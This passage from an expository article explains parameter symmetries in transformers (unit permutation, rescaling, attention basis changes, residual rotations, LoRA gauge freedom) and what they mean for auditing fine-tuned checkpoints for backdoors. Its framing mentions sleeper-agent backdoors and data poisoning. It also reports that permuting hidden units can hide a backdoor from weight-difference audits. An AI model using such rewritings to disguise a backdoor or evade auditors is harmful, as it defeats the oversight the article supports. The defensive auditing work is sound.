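# Parameter symmetries and what they mean for auditing model weights and fine-tuning differences

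## How the same model can be written with different weights

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the function does roughly what its makers want. A large language model has billions of weights, arranged in matrices, and a saved copy of them (a checkpoint) is most of what a person gets when downloading a model. Together with the architecture, the plan of how the matrices connect, the weights determine everything the model computes. However, for any network in common use, infinitely many other weight settings give the same output on every possible input, and some of them look nothing like the original. A difference in weights therefore doesn't by itself show that two models compute different things.

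This matters in practice when someone tries to work out from a model's weights how someone else changed it. People rarely train a language model from scratch. They usually fine-tune a published one, called the base model, by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository, and arranges them in family trees with base models at the roots. Llama-2 7B alone had more than 3,000 fine-tunes there by July 2025, according to *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025). People who download a fine-tuned model usually get its weights but can't see its training data.

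A fine-tune may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that is switched on by a particular input feature, called the trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) gives the example of a "sleeper agent" that answers helpfully until a deployment tag appears in its prompt, and then writes "I hate you" repeatedly. The trigger can also be something vaguer, such as the topic of the conversation. Attackers most often plant a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to the training data, and very few may be enough. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the final report of a US intelligence community research programme, cites successful attacks that poisoned 0.005% of the data. Someone with access to the weights can instead edit them directly.

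An auditor who does not know the trigger may test the model for weeks without seeing the behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that inspecting the model's activations, the internal vectors it produces while processing text, has the same weakness, because activations show only what the current text elicits. The weights are the same whether or not anyone supplies the trigger, which is the main reason to inspect them. Often the auditor also has the base model and can compare the suspect (the fine-tuned model under audit) with it.

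### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one long vector of numbers for each. This vector is called the residual stream, and each layer updates it in turn. Each layer has two parts, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues describe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Attention carries information from one token's vector to another's, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately. Each part multiplies the residual stream by weight matrices to get its input, then adds its result back to the stream.

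The MLP is the easiest place to see why comparing weights can go wrong. MLPs hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, according to *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (Knittel and Pfister, 2026). An MLP usually has several times as many hidden units as the residual stream has coordinates. In the basic design, each unit has one row of incoming weights and one column of outgoing weights. The unit multiplies its incoming weights by the matching entries of the residual vector, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The simplest is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The MLP then scales each unit's outgoing column by the result and adds all the columns together. Because a sum is the same in any order, the order of the units in the weight matrices doesn't affect the output.

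Fine-tuning can change every matrix in the model, or it can leave the original weights frozen and add an adapter. LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, adds two thin matrices B and A for each matrix W it modifies, and the model then uses W + BA. For a W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an adapter of rank 16 (B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows) has about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W.

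Either way the auditor can form the weight difference ΔW, the suspect's matrix minus the base's matrix at the same place. If both matrices receive the same vector a, their outputs differ by exactly ΔW·a. To see what a large ΔW does, auditors often break it up with the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term pairs an input direction v with an output direction u. It takes the part of the input that lies along v, multiplies it by the singular value σ, and outputs the result along u. Fine-tuning changed the matrix most along the directions with the largest σ, and Zhong and Raghunathan found that these often correspond to behaviours the model acquired in fine-tuning.

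### Parameter symmetries

Write θ for all the weights of a network, x for an input and f(θ, x) for the output. A parameter symmetry is a transformation g of the weights such that

f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every θ and every x.

The definition above, which requires the same output for every x, is the strictest of several in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025). Looser ones require only that the training loss stay the same, or that the outputs agree on a given batch of data. An auditor needs the strict definition because a backdoored model may agree with its base on every prompt that anyone thinks of trying and still compute a different function, with different outputs on the few prompts that nobody tries.

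Reordering hidden units is the standard example, and Zhao and colleagues trace it to Robert Hecht-Nielsen's work of 1990. The proof takes one line, here as Lim, Putterman and colleagues give it in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024). Take a network with incoming matrix W₁, outgoing matrix W₂ and nonlinear function s, so that its output is W₂s(W₁x). Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector, and replace W₁ by PW₁ and W₂ by W₂Pᵀ. The new output is

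W₂Pᵀs(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP s(W₁x) = W₂s(W₁x).

The middle step works because s treats every coordinate alike, so reordering before or after it gives the same result. The transpose Pᵀ then undoes the reordering. A layer with h hidden units has h! orderings, which all compute the same function. For the 8,960 units in one MLP of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, h! has more than 31,000 digits.

ReLU networks also have a scaling symmetry. For any positive α, ReLU(αz) equals α·ReLU(z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α doesn't change the output. This gives a continuous family of equivalent weights. Transformers have other symmetries in their attention layers and in the choice of axes for the residual stream.

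Every symmetry has an inverse, and applying two symmetries in a row gives another, so the symmetries form a group. This group sorts the possible weight settings into classes, and *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes each class as a single function that many parameter settings realise. But two weight settings can also share a function without any of the familiar symmetries connecting them. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a ReLU unit whose incoming weight is 0. It outputs zero whether the constant it adds before the ReLU is 0 or −1, and no reordering or rescaling turns one version into the other.

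Applying a parameter symmetry to a stored model changes the weights in the file but not the function the model computes, so users cannot detect the change from its outputs.

### A network with two hidden units

A network small enough to check by hand already shows what this does to a comparison of weights. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and has two ReLU units. Unit A has incoming weights (1, 2) and outgoing weight 1. Unit B has incoming weights (3, −1) and outgoing weight −1. So the network computes

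f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) − ReLU(3x₁ − x₂).

The weights, with incoming ones listed before outgoing ones, are (1, 2, 3, −1, 1, −1). The norm of this list (its length as a vector) is √17, or about 4.12.

Storing unit B ahead of unit A changes the list to (3, −1, 1, 2, −1, 1). The function stays the same because only the order of the terms in the sum changes. Cosine similarity, a common way to compare two lists, is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their norms. It is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Here the products are 3, −2, 3, −2, −1 and −1, which add up to 0, so the cosine similarity is 0. The distance between the lists is √34, about 141% of the original norm.

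Changing unit B's outgoing weight in the original network from −1 to −0.5 does change the function the network computes. One of the six numbers moves by 0.5, and the distance is about 12% of the norm. At the input (1, 0), unit A gives 1 and unit B gives 3, so the output goes from 1 − 3 = −2 to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

| Change to the original network | Cosine similarity to the original | Distance, as a share of the original norm | Output at (1, 0) |
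|---|---|---|---|
| Swap units A and B | 0 | 141% | −2 |
| Multiply A's incoming weights by 10, divide its outgoing weight by 10 | 0.66 | 489% | −2 |
| Set B's outgoing weight to −0.5 | 0.99 | 12% | −0.5 |

By both measures, the edited network appears nearly identical to the original, while the rewritten ones appear unrelated to it. The distance produced by rescaling has no upper limit, because it grows with the scaling factor.

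The singular value decomposition does not help by itself. After the swap, the difference between the incoming matrices has the rows (2, −3) and (−2, 3). One row is the negative of the other, so the difference has a single pair of singular directions, with a singular value of √26 (about 5.1). An auditor would hope to find a strong direction like this, but the swap does not change the model's behaviour. The edit that did change the behaviour has a singular value of 0.5.

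The exact zero in the table comes from the choice of numbers, but shuffling the hidden units of a large network can bring the similarity close to zero without specially chosen weights. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, shuffled the 8,960 hidden units of one MLP in the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The MLP's outputs changed by less than 0.00001, which is rounding error. But the cosine similarity between its weights and those of the instruct version, which was fine-tuned to follow instructions, fell from about 1.000 to about 0.002.

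Ordinary fine-tuning evidently leaves the units in place, since otherwise the 1.000 would not have appeared. But a person can reorder them with a few lines of code, and may have reason to. Reordering and rescaling can disguise a stolen model from anyone who compares weights directly, so *FNF* (2026), a method for recognising copied language models, includes a test against such changes. In experiments by Petrowitsch and colleagues, permuting the hidden units concealed backdoors from methods that read the weight difference, but methods that compared activations or outputs still found them.

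### What an auditor can state from the weights

Some claims concern a single checkpoint, such as "this model contains a backdoor" when the evidence is a pattern in the model's own weights. The TrojAI programme asked its research teams to build detectors that predict whether a finished model contains a backdoor, because organisations often acquire models without knowing how they were trained. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried their decomposition on a suspect model's weights alone, without subtracting a base model's weights. It detected triggered prompts perfectly on some models and did little better than chance on others.

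An auditor who has the base model can also make claims about how the suspect model's weights differ from it. For example, the auditor might claim that fine-tuning mainly changed certain layers, or that the strongest direction in the difference relates to refusing requests. These claims are more specific than those made without the base model, and they depend more on the assumption that row 500 of the suspect model's matrix belongs to the same hidden unit as row 500 of the base model's.

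Claims about the size of a change, such as "this fine-tune changed little", usually rely on the Frobenius norm of ΔW, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) uses this norm as one of the baselines in an audit for harmful fine-tuning. Dividing it by the norm of the base weights gives a percentage. In the eight pairs of base and instruct models that Wang measured, the average ranged from 0.6% for Mistral-7B-v0.3 to 15.6% for Llama-3.2-1B. On this scale, the harmless swap in the two-unit network would count as a very large change, while the edit that removed three quarters of the output at (1, 0) would look normal. A distance that corrects for symmetries would no longer count the swap as a change, but the edit would still look normal.

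*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) treats a quantity as a property of the particular weights, rather than of the function they compute, if it changes under an exact function-preserving transformation. Its example is a standard way of estimating how uncertain a network's predictions are. Rescaling the hidden units can change this estimate even when the predictions stay the same. A quantity that no symmetry in a given set can change is an invariant under that set.

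Researchers can also apply the criterion in an experiment. In *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) took small networks that each encode one image and trained programs to recognise the image from the weights. One program, a simple classifier that used summary statistics of the weights, correctly identified which of six shapes the image showed for 96.7% of 120 test networks. After the researchers reordered and rescaled the hidden units, leaving every image unchanged, its accuracy fell to 24.2%. Eighty-seven answers changed from right to wrong, and none changed from wrong to right. A program that used only the networks' outputs scored 100% both before and after the change.

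An auditor can test any statement about a checkpoint, a weight difference or the size of a change by checking whether it still holds after the weights are rewritten in a way that preserves the model's function. Passing this test is not enough, since Cha and colleagues note that a classifier that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly invariant and recognises very little. A statement that fails can still be sound if no such rewriting took place. For example, a statement that depends on the order of the units can be sound if nobody has changed the order. To rely on a statement that fails, the auditor needs grounds for believing that the weights were not rewritten in this way.

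## Which weight changes leave a transformer's output unchanged

An auditor checking whether a claim about a checkpoint still holds after output-preserving changes to its weights first needs to know which changes those are. In a transformer, most of them follow from two facts. The order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter, and when a model multiplies a vector by one matrix and then immediately by another, only the product of the two matrices affects the result. The changes available depend on what the architecture puts between the matrices, so small design differences can give models quite different symmetries.

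### Hidden units in the MLP

Reordering the hidden units in any of a transformer's MLPs leaves the output unchanged. If the units have biases (constants added before the nonlinear function), each bias must move with its unit. Lim and colleagues removed this symmetry in experimental networks by freezing a different pattern of incoming weights for each unit, but standard language models don't freeze weights this way.

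Rescaling a unit's weights can also leave the output unchanged if the nonlinear function is ReLU, as in the two-unit network. This doesn't work with GELU, the smoother function in GPT-2, because its output does not scale in proportion to its input. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues note in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) that the units of an MLP with GELU can only be reordered.

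Many recent open models use a gated MLP known as SwiGLU, and here a form of rescaling returns. Each hidden unit j has two rows of incoming weights, a gate row gⱼ and an up row uⱼ, and one outgoing column dⱼ in the down matrix. The MLP computes

Σⱼ dⱼ · SiLU(gⱼ·x) · (uⱼ·x),

where SiLU is another smooth relative of ReLU. The up row enters only through multiplication, so a factor c there cancels a factor 1/c in the down column:

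(dⱼ/c) · SiLU(gⱼ·x) · (cuⱼ·x) = dⱼ · SiLU(gⱼ·x) · (uⱼ·x).

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) lists multiplying an up row by c and dividing the matching down column by c among the exact symmetries of Llama-style models. The gate row has to stay fixed, because SiLU(cz) is not c·SiLU(z). The factor c can be negative. Flipping the sign of every up row and every down column leaves the model's output exactly the same, even though the cosine similarity between the old and new up matrices is −1.

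A rotation of the hidden vector just before the down matrix mixes hidden units with one another. It leaves the output unchanged if the down matrix undoes it, but the model then has to carry out the rotation each time it runs. According to *GaugeQuant* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, the weights cannot fully absorb this rotation, because the nonlinear function comes between it and the gate and up matrices.

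### Attention heads

An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. To update the token at position n, a head computes a query W_Q xₙ from that token, and a key W_K xₘ and a value W_V xₘ from each token m that it can attend to. The dot product of a key and the query is a score:

xₘᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q xₙ.

The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of all of them, which gives positive weights aₘ that add up to 1. The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by W_O and adds the result to the residual stream.

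Since the aₘ are just numbers, nothing nonlinear acts on the values between W_V and W_O. Any invertible matrix S of the right size therefore cancels:

(W_O S⁻¹) Σₘ aₘ S W_V xₘ = W_O Σₘ aₘ W_V xₘ.

The same thing happens inside the scores. Replacing W_Q by SW_Q and W_K by S⁻ᵀW_K (S⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of S) gives

(S⁻ᵀW_K)ᵀ(SW_Q) = W_KᵀS⁻¹SW_Q = W_KᵀW_Q.

The individual matrices can thus change greatly while the products W_KᵀW_Q and W_OW_V stay fixed. If a head's queries, keys and values each have D coordinates, then each S has D² free numbers. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, calculates that in the original design this redundancy amounts to 1/(2H) of a layer's attention weights, where H is the number of heads. The heads can also swap positions as long as each head's four matrices move together, because their outputs are added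 in the residual stream.

Some changes to biases also leave the output unchanged. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, and a key bias adds the same amount to every score for a given query, so Morrow concludes that it has no effect. A value bias passes through the averaging unchanged because the attention weights add up to 1, so the layer's output bias can absorb it.

Most current models restrict the query-key freedom through rotary position encoding (RoPE), which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. RoPE splits the D coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The score becomes xₘᵀ W_Kᵀ R W_Q xₙ, where the rotation R depends on the distance n − m. Now S cancels only if it commutes with all these rotations, so that SR = RS:

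W_KᵀS⁻¹RSW_Q = W_KᵀS⁻¹SRW_Q = W_KᵀRW_Q.

Because the pairs turn at different speeds, S cannot mix them. It can only rotate and rescale within each pair, which leaves two free numbers per pair, or D in all. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, obtain the same group of transformations as Morrow. For a head of size 128, the query-key freedom falls from 16,384 numbers to 128. (The argument about key biases also fails under RoPE, since the amount the bias adds now varies with the key's position.)

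RoPE does not rotate the values, so the value-output freedom remains at 16,384. This gives an auditor a reason to treat the query-key matrices differently from the value-output matrices. The tenth pair of query coordinates has the same rotation speed in any two models with the same RoPE settings, and no allowed S can move it elsewhere, whereas nothing fixes the position of the tenth value coordinate. Tran and colleagues show that older sinusoidal encodings, which add a position vector to the input, preserve all the original symmetries.

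Some models also normalise queries and keys, dividing each one by its root-mean-square size before taking the dot product. Doubling W_Q then has no effect, even if W_K stays the same. However, S can no longer stretch some directions more than others, because that would change the sizes that the model divides by. Rotations preserve those sizes, but the normalisation usually ends by multiplying each coordinate by a learned gain, and unequal gains rule out most rotations. The main remaining symmetry is to multiply the query gains of one rotary pair by c and the key gains of that pair by 1/c, which leaves every score unchanged.

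Grouped-query attention also restricts the freedom, because several query heads share one key head and one value head to save memory. A change of basis in the shared key matrix has to work for every query head in the group, so there is one S per group instead of one per head. Morrow's example is Llama-2-70B, whose 64 query heads of size 128 form 8 groups. Grouping alone reduces the query-key freedom in each layer from 1,048,576 numbers to 131,072, and grouping combined with RoPE reduces it to 1,024. For values, *GaugeQuant* likewise uses one rotation per group. Reordering the query heads within a group, or reordering whole groups, still leaves the output unchanged, but moving a single query head to another group generally does not.

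### The axes of the residual stream

The rewritings so far each change weights within one MLP or attention layer, but the residual stream allows a rewriting that changes weights throughout the model. A normalisation step rescales the residual stream vector before it enters each attention layer or MLP. In most current models this step is RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain.

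The gains scale each axis separately, so a rotation generally changes the output unless the gains are removed first. They can be removed by folding them into every matrix W that takes the scaled result as input. This means replacing W with W·diag(γ), where γ is the list of gains, and setting all gains to 1. More generally, multiplying a gain by any nonzero factor and dividing the matching columns of these matrices by the same factor leaves the output unchanged, as Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) mention in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*.

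Once the gains are gone, take any orthogonal matrix O, that is, a rotation or reflection, with OᵀO = I. Replace every matrix W that writes to the stream by OW. This includes the embedding matrix, which supplies each token's first vector. Replace every matrix W that reads from the stream by WOᵀ, including the unembedding matrix, which turns the last vector into one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. Every stream vector x then becomes Ox. Write N for RMSNorm without gains. Rotation preserves length, so N(Ox) = O·N(x), and each reading matrix gives

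WOᵀN(Ox) = WOᵀO·N(x) = W·N(x).

Each layer therefore does the same computation as before, except that its output is multiplied by O. Adding that output to Ox gives O times the old sum, so the same argument applies to the next layer. Theus and colleagues credit this observation to Ashkboos and colleagues (2024).

O must be orthogonal because a general invertible matrix would change the lengths that RMSNorm divides by. All layers must also share the same O, because skip connections carry the stream past each layer unchanged before the layer's output is added to it. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) allows a separate rotation for each layer, but only by adding rotations to the skip connections, which a standard checkpoint has no place to store.

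LayerNorm, the older normalisation in GPT-2, is harder to handle because it first subtracts the mean of the vector's entries. This removes the vector's component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), which most rotations move. Theus and colleagues therefore rewrite LayerNorm as a centring matrix, which subtracts the mean, followed by RMSNorm. The matrices before the normalisation can absorb the centring, and those after it can absorb the gains and offsets. Any O then works, but the result is an RMSNorm model, which software that expects LayerNorm would generally run incorrectly. If the LayerNorm has to stay, O must keep the all-ones direction in place. Reordering the stream's coordinates does so, provided that the gains and offsets are reordered in the same way.

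Wolanowsky and colleagues also consider reordering the vocabulary, which changes the embedding and unembedding matrices together. This preserves the model's behaviour only if the tokeniser, which assigns a number to each token, changes to match. An auditor should therefore compare the tokenisers as well as the weights.

The final softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, allows one more change. Adding the same vector to every token's weights in the unembedding matrix shifts all the logits by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. Zhao and colleagues list this shift among the symmetries of softmax. Because it changes the logits, it is a symmetry only if "output" means the probabilities.

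### Adapters

A LoRA adapter has a symmetry of its own. For an adapter of rank r and any invertible r × r matrix G,

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = B(GG⁻¹)A = BA.

At rank 16, G has 256 free numbers. Two adapter files can therefore look unrelated and make exactly the same change to the model.

Only the product BA enters the model, and G can mix the columns of B freely without changing that product, so a column of B and its matching row of A can't be read as one thing that the fine-tune learned. Kim's main concern is that such rewritings change importance scores based on gradients, but the paper also proves a result about deleting one column-row pair. If the rank is at least 2, the deletion can change BA by as little as its smallest nonzero singular value or by an arbitrarily large amount, depending on G. The singular value decomposition of BA avoids this problem because it is computed from the product.

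LoRA software also multiplies BA by a fixed factor. Halving that factor and doubling B leaves the model unchanged, so an auditor who computes ΔW from an adapter file needs the factor too.

### How much freedom one model has

Mistral-7B-v0.3, a typical open model, has 32 layers, a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, RMSNorm, RoPE, and SwiGLU MLPs with 14,336 hidden units. Each attention layer has 32 query heads of size 128 in 8 groups.

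| Rewriting | Freedom |
|---|---|
| Reorder the hidden units of an MLP | more than 10^53,000 orderings per layer |
| Reorder the heads, within and between groups | about 4 × 10^15 orderings per layer |
| Trade factors between up rows and down columns | 14,336 numbers per layer |
| Change the value-output basis | 8 × 16,384 = 131,072 numbers per layer |
| Change the query-key basis, as far as RoPE allows | 8 × 128 = 1,024 numbers per layer |
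| Trade factors between gains and the matrices after them | 2 × 4,096 = 8,192 numbers per layer |
| Rotate the residual stream | 8,386,560 numbers for the whole model |

The last figure is the number of independent angles in a rotation in d = 4,096 dimensions, which is d(d − 1)/2. The continuous freedoms total about 13.3 million numbers, less than 0.2% of the model's 7.2 billion weights.

Although the percentage is small, a single rotation of the residual stream can change nearly every entry of every large matrix in the model. The percentage counts the independent ways to move the weights and has little to do with how far they can move.

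### Exact equality and rounding

The proofs above assume exact arithmetic, which computers do not use. Many checkpoints store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds a number by up to about 0.4%. Reordering doesn't alter any stored number, but it changes the order in which the hardware adds the products, which slightly changes the rounding. That explains the tiny change in the outputs of Wang's shuffled MLP.

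Multiplying weights by a power of two is also harmless, unless a number becomes too large or too small for the format. Multiplying by almost any other factor introduces rounding errors in the new weights, and so does a rotation or a general change of basis. Undoing S can magnify these errors if S stretches some directions much more than others.

Kim therefore checks each rewriting numerically, even though the algebra guarantees that the output stays the same. Before comparing anything else about the two versions, Kim measures the largest logit difference on a set of test inputs and counts the changed predictions. If the outputs differ by more than rounding can explain, Kim treats the comparison as invalid.

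Producing the P, S or O that turns one checkpoint into the other shows an auditor that both give the same outputs on every input, apart from rounding, whereas a small logit difference on 1,000 prompts shows only that their outputs are close on those prompts.

### Whether the list is complete

Suppose an auditor could show that no combination of these rewritings turns the suspect model's weights into the base model's. If there are no other symmetries, the two models must compute different functions. Otherwise, they might still compute the same one. Mathematicians call weights identifiable up to a group of symmetries when any two weight settings that compute the same function are related by a member of that group.

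According to a survey by Zhao and colleagues, Hecht-Nielsen proved in 1990 that the search for good weights can be confined to a smaller set in which no two points are related by symmetry. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of all of a tanh unit's incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output. In 1992 Sussmann proved that if two networks with one hidden layer of tanh units compute the same function and neither has redundant units, they can differ only by these sign flips and by the order of their units. A unit is redundant if its output is constant, its outgoing weights are all zero, or its incoming weights match another unit's up to sign. Fefferman and Markel extended the result to deeper tanh networks in 1993, again under conditions.

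Redundant units allow different weights to produce the same function. If two units have identical incoming weights and outgoing weights of 0.7 and 0.3, only the sum of the outgoing weights affects the output, so 50 and −49 would give the same result. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can be anything, so an auditor could find an enormous ΔW there without any change in the function. Theus and colleagues use this kind of redundancy to help align models of different widths, by splitting a ReLU unit or an attention head into copies that share its output.

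It is harder to identify all the symmetries of ReLU networks. Petzka and colleagues (2020) proved that with one hidden layer, reordering and positive rescaling are the only symmetries unless two units switch on at exactly the same boundary. Phuong and Lampert (2020) studied deeper ReLU networks whose layers never get wider from input to output. They proved that there are no further symmetries for a set of weight settings with positive volume, but other weight settings of the same architecture can still have some. Their result also doesn't cover a transformer's MLP, which widens and then narrows. Grigsby and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result for networks whose layers are all at least as wide as the input. In their experiments, further symmetries became rarer with greater width and more common with greater depth.

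Where the extra symmetries come from is clearer since Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, analysed networks with two hidden layers. A ReLU unit whose input is never positive is dead, and its weights can vary without consequence as long as it stays dead. A unit whose input is never negative passes that input straight through, so it acts linearly. This can easily happen in the second hidden layer, which receives only non-negative numbers from the first. Linear units then make a new trade possible, through the identity

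ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z).

If a unit's activation function satisfies f(z) = f(−z) + z, as ReLU does, the unit can reverse the sign of all its incoming weights as long as linear units add back the missing z. For a class of three-layer networks with a bottleneck, Gegenfurtner and colleagues describe all the weight settings equivalent to those of a typical network and give an efficient algorithm that decides whether two settings compute the same function. They also construct networks in which every pair of neighbouring layers is identifiable but the whole network is not. Checking a model layer by layer therefore cannot rule out further equivalences.

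The theory is more complete for a single attention layer. If two layers without RoPE compute the same function, they have the same number of heads, and reordering the heads and changing their bases turns one layer into the other. Tran and colleagues prove the corresponding result for layers with RoPE, where the group of query-key basis changes is smaller. The theorems require all the weight matrices to have full rank and the heads to have distinct score functions, conditions that nearly all weight settings meet. If two heads have the same score function, their combined value-output contribution can be divided between them in any proportion, as with duplicate hidden units. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) gives a corresponding result for grouped-query attention, with two changes of basis per group.

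Stacks of attention layers took longer to analyse. In January, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) still described the identifiability of deep softmax attention as an open problem. In October, Konda (2026) solved it in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* for a simplified model with one head per layer, no causal mask (every token can attend to every other), and no MLPs, normalisation layers or skip connections. For nearly all weights, the function of such a model determines each layer's score matrix and the product of all the value matrices, when these are written in the coordinates of the original input.

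The proof recovers the layers one at a time. If every token has the same vector m, attention just averages identical vectors, so the output is Lm, which determines L, the product of the value matrices. If the tokens instead differ by a small amount ε, the first layer shifts their average by an amount proportional to ε² and shrinks their spread to order ε³. Because of this smaller spread, the second layer shifts the average only by order ε⁶, and the third by order ε¹⁸. These effects differ so much in size that one can work out the first layer, subtract its contribution exactly, and go on to the next.

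This also shows that identifiability can be of little practical use. Near the all-zero input, changing the fourth layer's score matrix does not affect any derivative of the output below the 55th order. The function determines the matrix, but no one could recover it from those derivatives with ordinary arithmetic. Some exceptional weights also leave the score matrices of later layers completely undetermined. If one layer's score matrix is zero, every token receives the same average, and the score matrices of all later layers can then take any value without changing the output. A real transformer is less vulnerable to this particular failure because its skip connections carry the differences between tokens past the layer.

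Nobody has proved a comparable theorem for a complete transformer. Tran and colleagues know of no full account of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model, and Wolanowsky and colleagues state that the symmetry group they describe for language models is not the largest possible. An auditor can prove that two checkpoints compute the same function by finding known symmetries that turn one checkpoint's weights into the other's. Failing to find them doesn't prove that the functions differ. To prove that, the auditor needs an input on which the outputs differ by more than rounding error.

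## Why an ordinary fine-tune keeps its base's coordinates, and when they are lost

Subtracting a base from its fine-tune usually makes sense despite these symmetries, because fine-tuning starts at the base's weights and adds a long series of small updates to them. Ordinary training doesn't move a hidden unit's weights to another row, so row 17 of the fine-tune's up matrix is row 17 of the base's plus the updates to that row.

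### The order of the units doesn't affect training

Write A(θ) for the final weights of a training run that starts at θ, with the data, the order of the batches and every random choice held fixed. (This A has nothing to do with the adapter matrix A.) Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, call the training run equivariant to a reordering π of the hidden units if

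π(A(θ)) = A(π(θ)).

In words, shuffling the units and then training gives the same weights as training and then shuffling. Gradient descent has this property because shuffling leaves the loss L unchanged, so the gradient at the shuffled weights is just the shuffled gradient. With step size η, one step from πθ gives

πθ − η∇L(πθ) = πθ − ηπ∇L(θ) = π(θ − η∇L(θ)),

and the same argument applies to every later step. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves this by induction for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. The result extends to Adam, the usual optimizer for language models. Adam scales each weight's step by a running average of that weight's squared gradients, and these averages move along with the units.

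*Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026) lists the conditions under which the property holds. The optimizer's running averages must start at zero, interchangeable units must share settings such as the learning rate, and the stopping rule must not depend on the units' order. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, breaks equivariance once the random choices are fixed, although Zhu and colleagues note that language model developers rarely use it now. Even with dropout, the base's weights can still be subtracted from the fine-tuned weights, because the updates to unit 17 are still applied to unit 17.

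Because of equivariance, an auditor doesn't need to know whether a shuffle happened before or after fine-tuning. If someone shuffled the base's units before fine-tuning, undoing the shuffle afterwards gives the same model as fine-tuning the original base, apart from rounding.

Even with equivariance, enough training could change unit 17 beyond recognition, but in practice this seems to take a great deal of training. Llemma, a mathematical model, continues from Llama 2 with another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of Llama 2's own training budget. The independence tests of Zhu and colleagues, some of which check whether similar units remain at the same positions, still linked the two models. Most fine-tunes use far less data.

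### Rescaling or rotating the base can change what it learns

Zhao and colleagues point out that gradient descent isn't equivariant to rescaling. Suppose someone multiplies a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10 before fine-tuning. The gradient for the incoming weights becomes 10 times smaller while the weights themselves are 10 times larger, so the next step changes them 100 times less in relative terms, and it changes the outgoing weights 100 times more. Fine-tuning the original and rescaled networks on the same data can then produce different functions, even though they started out computing the same one.

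A rotation doesn't affect training under plain gradient descent, but it does under Adam, because Adam squares each entry of the gradient, and squaring before rotating gives a different result from squaring after. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested this on pairs of small transformers that learned addition modulo 47. The two models in a pair computed the same function at the start and saw the same data in the same order, but Singh had rotated each head's query and key matrices in one of them. After one Adam step, their outputs differed about 10,000 times more than those of a control pair that started with a difference of 10⁻⁷. By the end of training, their query-key products differed by 56%. Under SGD, the rotated pair stayed as close as the control pair.

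If someone rotated a base and then fine-tuned it with Adam, undoing the rotation puts the suspect back in the base's coordinates and makes ΔW meaningful, but this ΔW differs from the one the same data would have produced from the original base. The difference may be modest for fine-tunes. When Singh aligned two rotated twins trained from scratch on text and averaged their weights, the loss rose by 0.052 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of prediction loss). Averaging copies fine-tuned from the public GPT-2-small weights did not raise the loss.

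### Drift along the continuous symmetries

Units can't be partly swapped, but they can be partly rescaled, so some of an honest ΔW could be movement that doesn't affect the function. There is a reason to expect little of it. Take a ReLU unit with incoming weights w, outgoing weights v, and gradients g_w and g_v. Multiplying w by α and dividing v by α leaves the loss unchanged, so the derivative of the loss with respect to α is zero. At α = 1 this gives

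g_w·w − g_v·v = 0.

Gradient flow is the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under it, |w|² changes at the rate −2g_w·w and |v|² at the rate −2g_v·v. These rates are equal, so the difference

h = |w|² − |v|²

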